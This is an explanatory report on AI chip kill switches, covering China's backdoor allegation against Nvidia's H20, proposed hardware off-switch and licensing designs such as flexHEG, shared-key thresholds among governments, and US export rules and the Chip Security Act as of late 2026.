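Each method could miss a backdoor. Grinding down a chip destroys it, so inspectors can only examine samples and assume that the others are the same. Comparing an H20 with an H100 might reveal a circuit that Nvidia added only for China, but not one that both chips share. Traffic recordings reveal a backdoor only if it is active, and a chip with its own timer might ignore the host's clock. Even a perfect firmware review would cover only one version, and inspectors would have to repeat it for the next.

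Hidden triggers are the hardest part of inspecting a chip. Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible numbers, so inspectors trying a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. They might find the circuit or code that checks the number, but they couldn't rule out a hidden trigger by testing.

China could prove its allegation by demonstrating one working backdoor. Nvidia can't settle the matter as easily, because even if the H20 passed many inspections, people could still suspect that the inspectors had missed something.

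The lack of an example is still modest evidence in Nvidia's favour. China has plenty of H20s, capable laboratories and a strong motive to examine the chips. The summer of 2025 would have been a good time to publish a discovery, since state media were already calling the H20 unsafe. An intelligence agency might have preferred to keep a discovery secret and study it, so the lack of a published one doesn't prove that nobody found anything. Nvidia also had a lot to lose from a backdoor, since China brought in $17 billion, or 13% of the company's sales, in the financial year that ended in January 2025.

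### How China restricted Nvidia's chips

After the summons, China discouraged companies from using the H20 but did not ban it outright. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had sent notices to companies over several weeks. The guidance was strongest against using the chip for government and national-security work, by private as well as state companies.

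The dispute then moved to the H200, a better chip than the H20. The H200 is an improved H100, and the United States had banned its export to China. After trade negotiations in 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. By May 2026 his administration had cleared sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but this time the Chinese government held up the sales.

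In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, which means running a trained model, officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips. These details come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences Beijing granted case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, at least three times the number Beijing was reportedly willing to approve.

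On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, for over $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 per card. Other chips arrived illegally. Huang, who had returned as chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips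 into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Chinese suppliers were gaining market share even before the summons. The brokerage Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, and that China would meet 55% of its own demand by 2027, up from 17% in 2024 (Sun, 2025). Sun reported these forecasts on 6 August 2025, before news of the official notices, so the notices are unlikely to explain them. Buyers had other reasons to switch, including the American ban in April.

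### Security, bargaining or industrial policy

Chen thought the summons was mainly a political signal to a Chinese audience. Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China for more than a year, but the CAC acted two weeks after the United States allowed sales to resume and a few days after trade talks in Stockholm. By questioning the chip without banning it, China could present itself as willing to stop buying it. Chen expected sales to remain strong, but officials soon began discouraging companies from buying the chip.

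The state media's arguments also suggest industrial policy. Yuyuantiantan complained that the H20 was slow and used too much electricity, problems that may be good reasons to buy another chip but are unrelated to backdoors. It put the chip's efficiency at about 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5.

China's treatment of the H200 is stronger evidence that officials did not think they had found a kill switch. The H200 is more powerful than the H20 but belongs to the same Hopper generation, and Nvidia signs its firmware. If the CAC had discovered that Nvidia could turn off Hopper chips remotely, it would be strange for the government to let the country's largest internet companies train their models on tens of thousands of them. If officials only suspected a risk, they might allow the chips in private data centers but keep them out of government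 ones, and the August 2025 notices fit that approach.

The preference for Chinese chips in inference is harder to interpret. It gives Huawei and other Chinese vendors a large market for chips that may not yet be good enough for the most demanding training. It also makes sense as a security measure, because disabling the chips that run a company's chatbot would cut off millions of users that day, whereas disabling its training cluster would delay its next model.

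Beijing's limits on the H200 look more like an import quota than a technical safeguard. They reportedly depend on how many chips a company wants and what it will use them for, and nobody has reported that they depend on the results of an inspection. A government with purely technical worries would probably ask for source code, inspect some chips, and relax its limits if it found nothing.

Still, China had good reason to worry about depending on Nvidia even if the H20 contained no backdoor. The United States had shown in April 2025 that it could end sales suddenly. In November 2026 the supply stopped again, even though the US government had approved the sales. Chinese companies that had just installed their first H200s did not know whether they could buy more.

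## Off switches that could be built into future chips

Nobody has shown that an accelerator on sale contains an off switch, but researchers have published several proposals for one. The closest existing product is Intel's server processor with paid features, which stay on permanently once bought. The proposed AI chips would instead need permissions that expire, so whoever grants them could stop a chip by not renewing them.

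### Operating licences

An operating licence is a renewable cryptographic permission that a chip would need to run at full speed. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide such a scheme into three parts: a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter on the chip that counts the work, and a throttling action that stops or slows the chip when the count reaches the limit.

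A regulator, the vendor or a group of governments could hold the key that signs the licences. To renew a licence, the chip sends the key holder a new random number and the key holder signs a licence for that number, as in the dead man's switch described earlier. The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice or copying it to a second chip.

Owners don't need a live internet link to renew a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which presents the scheme as a "pause button" for governments, proposes delivering licences over a network or on physical media.

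The length of a licence determines how quickly the key holder can shut chips down. With 90-day licences, a shutdown could take 90 days. With one-day licences it would take a day at most, but a two-day breakdown at the key holder's office would stop every chip in the scheme. O'Gara and colleagues leave the best length as an open question.

### What firmware could do on present chips

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal operating licence that a vendor could add to existing chips with a firmware update. The licence measures use in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 6.8 days on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

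This version uses serial numbers instead of random ones. Each licence names one chip and carries a higher number than the licence before it. The chip records the highest number it has used and rejects any licence whose number isn't higher. The key holder can then issue several licences in advance, but the chip needs permanent memory that its owner can't rewrite. For chips without such memory, Petrie uses random numbers instead.

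The chip also needs signed firmware and a way to block older versions, or the owner could reinstall firmware that has no licence check. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all these features. It doesn't show how much of the protected memory is free, and Petrie thought there might be only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each weekly licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years.

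Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment up to a year. The work would probably be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to recognise a particular kind of program. More than two years later, Nvidia isn't known to have built what Petrie described, and the company has publicly opposed kill switches.

Firmware has limits that more engineering time would not remove. The first is that owners must install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or that owners who refuse could lose their warranty or easy access to future chips. These threats might work on a neocloud, but a smuggler who already has H100s would keep the old firmware.

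An owner who did install the update could save up licences before a dispute. To prevent this, the key holder could issue a new licence only after receiving a signed report from the chip that it had used the previous one.

A firmware licence also leaves the vendor with more power than the regulator. Petrie thinks regulators should decide who gets a licence, since a vendor might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity. But the regulator's public key is in the chip's firmware. The vendor signs that firmware, so it could release a version with a different key or no licence check.

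### Slowing a chip by degrees

Most of these designs stop a chip or slow it drastically. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) consider a full shutdown too blunt because it also stops harmless work on the same chip. They propose circuits that restrict the chip's cache, a small, fast memory that AI programs use constantly.

They tested the idea in a simulator of Nvidia's A100, an older data-center accelerator, but have not built it into a physical chip. When they cut the cache to an eighth of its size, the chip processed prompts up to 80% more slowly, taking up to five times as long, but its speed at generating answers hardly changed. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed answer generation instead.

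The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. Something must first trigger the circuits, and Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority. An owner could block the command, so a design meant to work against owners would probably have to slow the chip whenever a licence expired.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

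If a chip has only one licence check, an attacker who defeats it can use the whole chip. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes building thousands of security blocks into the chip's circuits, each with its own random-number generator, licence check and allowance.

Each block can control a very small but essential job, such as part of an addition or sending data left or right. If a block stops doing its job, the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuits beside them, and repeat this for each chip.

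The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors for each one, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

At each renewal, the chip collects a random number from every block, sends the numbers out in one batch, and delivers each returned licence to the right block. Like the H100, the blocks contain only a public key, so an attacker cannot steal a signing key from them.

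The manufacturer builds that public key into the circuit, so the vendor couldn't replace it with a firmware update. Petrie's earlier design did allow this. It also means nobody could replace the public key if the matching private key were stolen. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch.

Petrie estimates that roughly 10 kB of data must leave the chip. Each random number is 128 bits, or 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks would produce 16 kB and 10,000 would produce 160 kB. At 10 kB per chip, a data center with 10,000 accelerators would have to send about 100 MB at every renewal.

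That is a small file, but the owner of a data center with no outside connection might still refuse to let it out. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, so a chip rigged to leak data could hide stolen information in the batch. Petrie acknowledges the concern, particularly for isolated sites.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip powers on. In the earlier example of a data center with its cable cut, the owner had 29 days left on its licences. With Petrie's blocks, any chip that lost power, even briefly, would lose those days. Ordinary maintenance could have the same effect, since technicians often deal with a faulty GPU by restarting its server.

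Petrie describes several other limits:

- The leading chip designers would have to do much of the work, and new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace what is already in use.
- The blocks take up little area but could complicate the chip's layout.
- A flaw in the blocks could stop a chip whose owner has a valid licence.
- Outsiders would have to investigate the design, the manufacturing and the handling of the keys before they could trust the system.

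Losing the licence key could be worse than having it stolen. If someone destroyed every copy, no one could issue another licence and all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a different approach, called flexHEG. The AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read, encrypt or block it.

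The guarantee processor can work in two ways. In the first, it only produces signed statements, such as a statement that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing. The developer can use the statement to prove this to a foreign government without revealing the model. This version gives nobody the power to stop the chip.

In the second, the guarantee processor enforces rules, which could include blocking training runs above a certain size or requiring an operating licence for them. Requiring a licence for all use of the chip would create a remote off switch.

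The enclosure protects both chips from physical tampering by their owner. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases the secret keys inside and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The designers keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The rules can change after the sale. The designers suggest that the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. This would spread security fixes, but it would also create an off switch even if the chip didn't need an operating licence, because whoever signs the updates could stop signing them.

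To limit this power, the proposal includes baseline rules, which its designers compare to a bill of rights. The chip would return to these rules when its licence or its current rules expired. The chip might always be able to work in a small cluster, for instance, or run a particular model that governments had approved as safe. But owners could refuse later changes to the baseline rules, so a loophole in them might be permanent.

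The designers want to publish the guarantee processor's design and source code. Foreign experts could then take sample chips apart and compare them with the published design. Inspectors looking for a backdoor in an H20 have no such design to check against. The AI chip's design could remain secret, because the guarantee processor would control everything that went in or out of the chip.

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, came up with the original idea for the design. In his talk on it, *flexHEG*, he says that governments should be able to prevent certain computations even if the owner resists. He also says that owners should be able to trust that the system won't spy on them and that nobody has a secret way to shut down their chips. Under these conditions, an off switch would be acceptable only if its rules were public.

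Davidad also wants the system to work in a building that data can enter but not leave. The main version of Petrie's security blocks would not work there, because the blocks must send out random numbers. A guarantee processor could receive signed rules by broadcast, perhaps every ten minutes, and send nothing back. It would need a reliable clock of its own, because otherwise the owner could keep feeding it old rules.

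Even a perfect guarantee processor could not determine why someone was using a model. A program that searches software for security flaws performs the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The designers therefore expect governments to keep using inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

### Attacks by the owner

Chip makers usually try to protect an owner from outsiders, but an off switch has to work against the owner, who physically has the chip and can study it for as long as necessary.

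Ansari considers three kinds of attacker. Companies avoiding a licence fee would mostly look for software bugs, and existing protections can stop many of them. Well-funded criminal groups could also attack some chips physically. A state could use a specialist laboratory to alter a chip's circuits, but altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. Ansari is more worried that a state might tamper with the design or the factory, which could affect an entire production run.

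The two hardware designs have different weaknesses. An attacker can't defeat all of Petrie's blocks at a single point, but each one is exposed, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. A sealed enclosure is easier to strengthen, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system. Nobody has yet published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by checking all its traffic.

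Ansari argues that off switches don't have to be unbreakable. For companies and criminals, an attack only needs to cost more than obeying the rules. For states, it may be enough that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find later, as in nuclear inspections. Relying on traces suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it would be much less useful in a dispute like the earlier example, where the owner has barred the vendor from the site and doesn't care who knows it has broken the switch.

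### How close the designs are to production

Surveys of these designs use different scales but agree that none is ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives restrictions built into hardware a "low" readiness rating, which means that no working prototype exists and important details are still undefined.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) seems more optimistic. It rates both firmware licences and flexHEG "medium", meaning that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems in a year. This is compatible with the less optimistic rating, because a device can lack a prototype and still be buildable. Scher and Thiergart also assume political support comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have low confidence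 in most of their estimates. They consider firmware licences on current chips very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones went on sale, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work.

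Ansari cites a similar estimate of 5.5 to eight years, with 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread. If a vendor had started when Ansari's survey appeared in April 2026, most advanced AI would be running on such chips by sometime between late 2031 and early 2034.

| Design | Status | Rating | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licence in firmware | Proposal | Medium (Scher and Thiergart) | Up to 1 year (Petrie); 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
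| Embedded off-switches | Proposal | Requires research and development (Ansari) | 5.5–8 years, including replacement of older chips (Ansari) |
| FlexHEG | Proposal, with prototypes of some parts | Medium (Scher and Thiergart); requires research and development (Ansari) | 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart); 3.7–7.9 years if built into new chips (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Circuits that slow a chip by degrees | Simulation | Not rated | No estimate |
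| Control shared among several governments | Proposal | Speculative (Ansari) | No estimate |

Retrofitting existing servers could be faster than waiting for new chips. Technicians could replace a server's network card with one that performed the guarantee processor's functions, then seal the server in an enclosure. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG for existing chips in less than two years. But someone would need access to the servers to install it, so it would not help a vendor whose customer had already refused access.

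AI could also speed up the design work. Davidad expects AI to make it much cheaper to prove that software has no exploitable bugs. It would do less to speed up the replacement of old chips, which depends on how fast factories can produce new ones and how soon owners buy them.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) names the difficulty of building these mechanisms and fitting them into real systems as the main barrier, but Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political. Political support would also determine when the engineering starts, because without a law like the one Congressman Bill Foster wants, Nvidia has little reason to build a feature that might drive away foreign customers.

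### How many key holders can stop the chips

One answer to the political objection is to divide the licence key among several governments. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, calls the key that signs licences "the locus of governance authority". Whoever holds it decides which chips run, so the number of signatures a licence needs matters as much as the design of the switch.

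Suppose that *n* governments each hold a key, and a chip accepts a licence only if at least *t* of them have signed it. If *k* governments refuse, *n* − *k* are left to sign. Renewal fails when *n* − *k* is less than *t*, so the smallest group that can shut the chips down has this many members:

*n* − *t* + 1

Requiring more governments to sign for chips to keep running makes a shutdown easier. If three of five must sign, it takes three refusals to shut the chips down, but if all five must sign, one refusal is enough.

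| Signatures needed, out of five | Governments that can stop the chips by refusing | Keys a thief needs to keep the chips running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns always add up to six, or *n* + 1 in general, so better protection against theft makes the system more vulnerable to a boycott. Petrie (2024) suggests requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, and any four could stop the chips by refusing.

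A government may miss a renewal without openly refusing, because it has lost its key, suffered a cyberattack or is too busy with an election to answer. The effect on the chips is the same as a refusal. Suppose each of the five governments independently has a 5% chance of missing a renewal. If all five must sign, about 23% of renewals will fail by accident (1 − 0.95⁵), and the chips will stop. If only three must sign, a renewal will fail only when at least three governments miss it, which would happen about 0.12% of the time.

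The alternative is a chip that runs until *t* governments vote to stop it. With a threshold of three out of five, it again takes three governments to stop the chips, but a government that does nothing now helps to keep them running. If two of the five drop out, any one of the remaining three can shut the chips down under the renewal rule by refusing to sign, whereas under the stop-vote rule any one of them can prevent a shutdown by withholding its vote.

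Owners would probably prefer the stop-vote rule, since they would no longer have to worry about lost keys and slow officials. But the rule has a serious weakness, because the votes must reach the chip and the owner controls what reaches it. An owner who learned that three governments had voted to stop its chips could block the message.

The designers could make the chip require a regular signed message confirming that fewer than three governments had voted to stop. But whoever sent that message could stop the chip by withholding it, which would make the scheme a renewal scheme again. To work reliably against an owner who is willing to block messages, an off switch has to stop the chip when messages stop arriving.

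The threshold also matters less if a few key holders can change it. Davidad wants the key holders to be able to change who belongs to their group, so that a system run by one country could later become international. If any three of five members could do this, they could expel the other two and lower the threshold to one. Davidad's design would also allow updates that permanently rule out certain later changes, which could protect the minority if the members agreed on them early enough.

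Ansari rates shared control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype and basic questions remain open, such as what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. The vendor's signing key is another problem. If a chip needed licences from three of five governments but took their public keys from firmware signed by Nvidia, Nvidia could write new firmware that accepted only its own licences. An owner who installed it would then depend on Nvidia alone, whatever the governments had agreed.

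## What governments can order a chip vendor to do

Nvidia is an American company, so it has to obey American law even when a chip and its owner are abroad. A government that can compel the vendor can use the vendor's signing key without stealing it. American law gives the US government strong powers to make Nvidia withhold things from a customer, but much weaker powers to make it disable chips the customer already owns.

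### What American export rules already cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced AI chips from American companies. Exporters of controlled chips need a licence, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that they can't presume BIS will approve one. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did to Nvidia over the H20 in April 2025.

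A licence can carry conditions that last after the chips have shipped. A rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, requires the company that receives the chips to screen its own customers, to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Nvidia therefore depends on its customer to meet the terms of the licence. Another condition, which applies before shipment, limits sales of a product to China and Macau to half of what the vendor ships to customers in the United States.

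Export rules cover software as well as hardware, so BIS can also stop a vendor from sending updates. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a licence to supply it. BIS then issued a temporary licence that let these companies keep updating Huawei phones people already owned, but allowed the licence to lapse in August 2020. The rules largely exempt software that a company publishes for anyone to download, so BIS may not be able to block Nvidia's ordinary drivers.

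Export controls can also cover software licences. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified its controls on certain software keys that allow a customer to use a product. If chips ever needed operating licences, BIS could probably treat each renewal as an export and refuse it.

The rules also forbid anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally, so Nvidia is obeying the law as well as protecting its business when it refuses to repair smuggled H100s.

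Under settled law, BIS can make Nvidia stop selling, updating and repairing chips, and can make some monitoring a condition of a sale. None of these powers requires Nvidia to change a chip already in a customer's data center.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the same announcement, so the agency that licenses chips isn't the only part of the government setting terms for vendors.

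According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, resell or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's parent company is headquartered in one of those places.

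The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

- 1,979 × 8 = about 15,800 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

A neocloud in Malaysia could therefore rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold, but not 1,000. It couldn't avoid the rule by putting 400 chips in each of two buildings if it ran them as one system, because the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centers.

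The rule also covers changes of use after a sale. If the neocloud bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it might then need a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. A data center that already served such customers when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it must stop serving them or "face future export restrictions". The rule creates no way to switch off the chips. The government is threatening to withhold the next order, as Nvidia does with its customers.

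A vendor's main new burden is finding out who will rent its chips, which a location check can't establish. Nvidia may not be able to claim ignorance, because American export law generally treats a company as knowing a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. BIS can therefore attach conditions to many more sales than before. Eleven days after the rule took effect, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its monitoring program.

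The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-center deals contestable. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up data centers to be important issues.

### Could Washington order an update that disables chips?

No export rule expressly lets BIS order a vendor to write firmware that disables chips abroad, and BIS isn't known to have tried. The government would need to base such an order on another legal authority.

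The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is one law the US government might use to give orders to a chip vendor. Once a president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act allows the government to "direct and compel" various dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. A government lawyer could argue that a Chinese company's H100s are such property, and that Nvidia's signing key gives it a power over them that the president may order it to use. Nvidia could answer that Congress meant the act for freezing bank accounts and blocking shipments, not for making a company sabotage its own products. It could also cite the Supreme Court's narrow reading of the act in February 2026, when the court held that it didn't authorise tariffs.

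The closest test of this kind of order came in February 2016, when a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would remove some of the passcode protections on an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. The phone would run the software only if Apple signed it. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple refused, arguing among other things that the act didn't authorize such an order. The FBI then found another way into the phone, and the government dropped the case in March, so no higher court decided the question. A magistrate in New York had refused the government a similar order in a separate case.

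An order to disable accelerators would be harder to defend. The FBI had a criminal investigation and one phone, which was already in its possession. An order to Nvidia might cover thousands of machines in another country whose owners hadn't been accused of a crime. Disabling them without permission could also be a crime in that country, so Nvidia's local staff might face prosecution for something an American court had ordered.

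Even if Nvidia lost in court and signed the firmware, no American court could make a data center in Shenzhen install it.

The government could get an off switch into future chips much more easily by refusing to license exports of any chip without one. It could argue that it was only setting a condition on a sale. The vendor could still challenge the condition, but BIS has wide discretion over licences, and a vendor that refused to comply would lose the sale in the meantime. The condition wouldn't affect chips already in use.

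### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would require checks that exported AI chips haven't gone to forbidden countries. Successive versions of the bill have given vendors and the Commerce Department more freedom over how and when to do these checks.

The strictest version is the *Chip Security Act* as Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Companies with export licences would have to report credible evidence that a chip had been moved, transferred to a different user or tampered with.

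This version defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as any physical, software, firmware or hardware security mechanism, which would include an off switch. Commerce would also have to study several stronger measures, including checks on what work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing or disabling them. If Commerce judged such a method appropriate, it would have to make it compulsory within two years. The bill could therefore have led to a kill switch, though it didn't order one. It was before Congress when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that July.

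The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes congressman John Moolenaar praising the bill for "implementing location verification". But *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's version made location verification only one of about four options and left the choice to the Commerce Department.

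Huizenga kept this approach in a text dated 28 June 2026, which he offered as an amendment, apparently to the House's version of the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists these options:

- Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the approved site.
- An American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. An American company must also certify that it keeps secure control of them.
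- A landmark server checks the chip's location by signal delay, using secure software or firmware.
- The vendor uses another method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

These options affect owners differently. Microsoft could confirm that the chips in its Singapore data center were still there. A Malaysian neocloud could do this only with Commerce's approval, so it would be more likely to face inspections or location checks.

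The table compares the main requirements, using Rehman's quotations for the March version.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Compulsory | One option | One option |
| First requirement due after enactment | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |
| Study of stronger measures due | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
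| If Commerce finds stronger measures appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |
| Latest date for stronger measures | 3 years | 4 years | 4 years |

If Congress passed the June text in December 2026, the first checks might not become compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman, who notes having no legal experience, thinks this is far too slow. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give a smuggler time to move the evidence. That seems right, although Commerce could fix it when it writes the detailed rules.

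Commerce would also gain the power to keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. It could demand the information for this record from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips. The Congressional Budget Office counts this as a new duty for companies in the supply chain that don't need an export licence themselves. It expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees for the whole scheme, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people can't inspect many data centers, so BIS would presumably have to rely on vendors and cloud companies for most of the checking.

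### What the bill's text would allow on kill switches

Under one clause of the June text, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The bill also wouldn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

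The clause allows Commerce never to require a kill switch, but doesn't forbid it from requiring one. Another clause preserves any other enforcement powers Commerce has under export law. In the later study, Commerce could also examine any method it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and could then require suitable "enhanced" mechanisms.

A future administration might therefore argue that the bill allows it to require a kill switch. A vendor would reply that the bill is about detecting diversion, and that Congress mentioned kill switches only to show that it didn't want them. The vendor's reading seems more natural, but an explicit ban on kill switches would have settled the matter.

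The bill would do little about chips that are already abroad. Its requirements apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that stayed with the same owner in the same building would not need a new mechanism, though Commerce could still try to verify where it was.

Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A vendor losing customers to Huawei would have reason to ask for a waiver.

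### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is not law. Its supporters have been trying to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the bill.

The other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, concern what companies may export, so they have less to do with chips that a vendor has already sold. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. The Match Act deals with chipmaking machines and would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt controls like the American ones.

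By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators still had to agree on a single text, which Rehman expected in December.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he backed the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee oversees export controls in the Senate, so his opposition could have kept the bills out of the defense bill. His support makes their inclusion more likely, but doesn't decide which version of the Chip Security Act would become law. If Congress leaves the act out and doesn't pass it separately before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will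 have to start again with a new bill.

### Can vendors do what the bill asks?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since given a different account of Nvidia's position.

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed the company could do what the bill would require. He recalled that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing, and that Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

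Foster wants the bill to pass and is describing private conversations, so his word alone isn't strong evidence. But Nvidia supported his account about two weeks after the interview, when it announced that foreign neoclouds would have to verify the identity and location of their GPUs. It would be odd for Nvidia to require this if it thought it couldn't be done.

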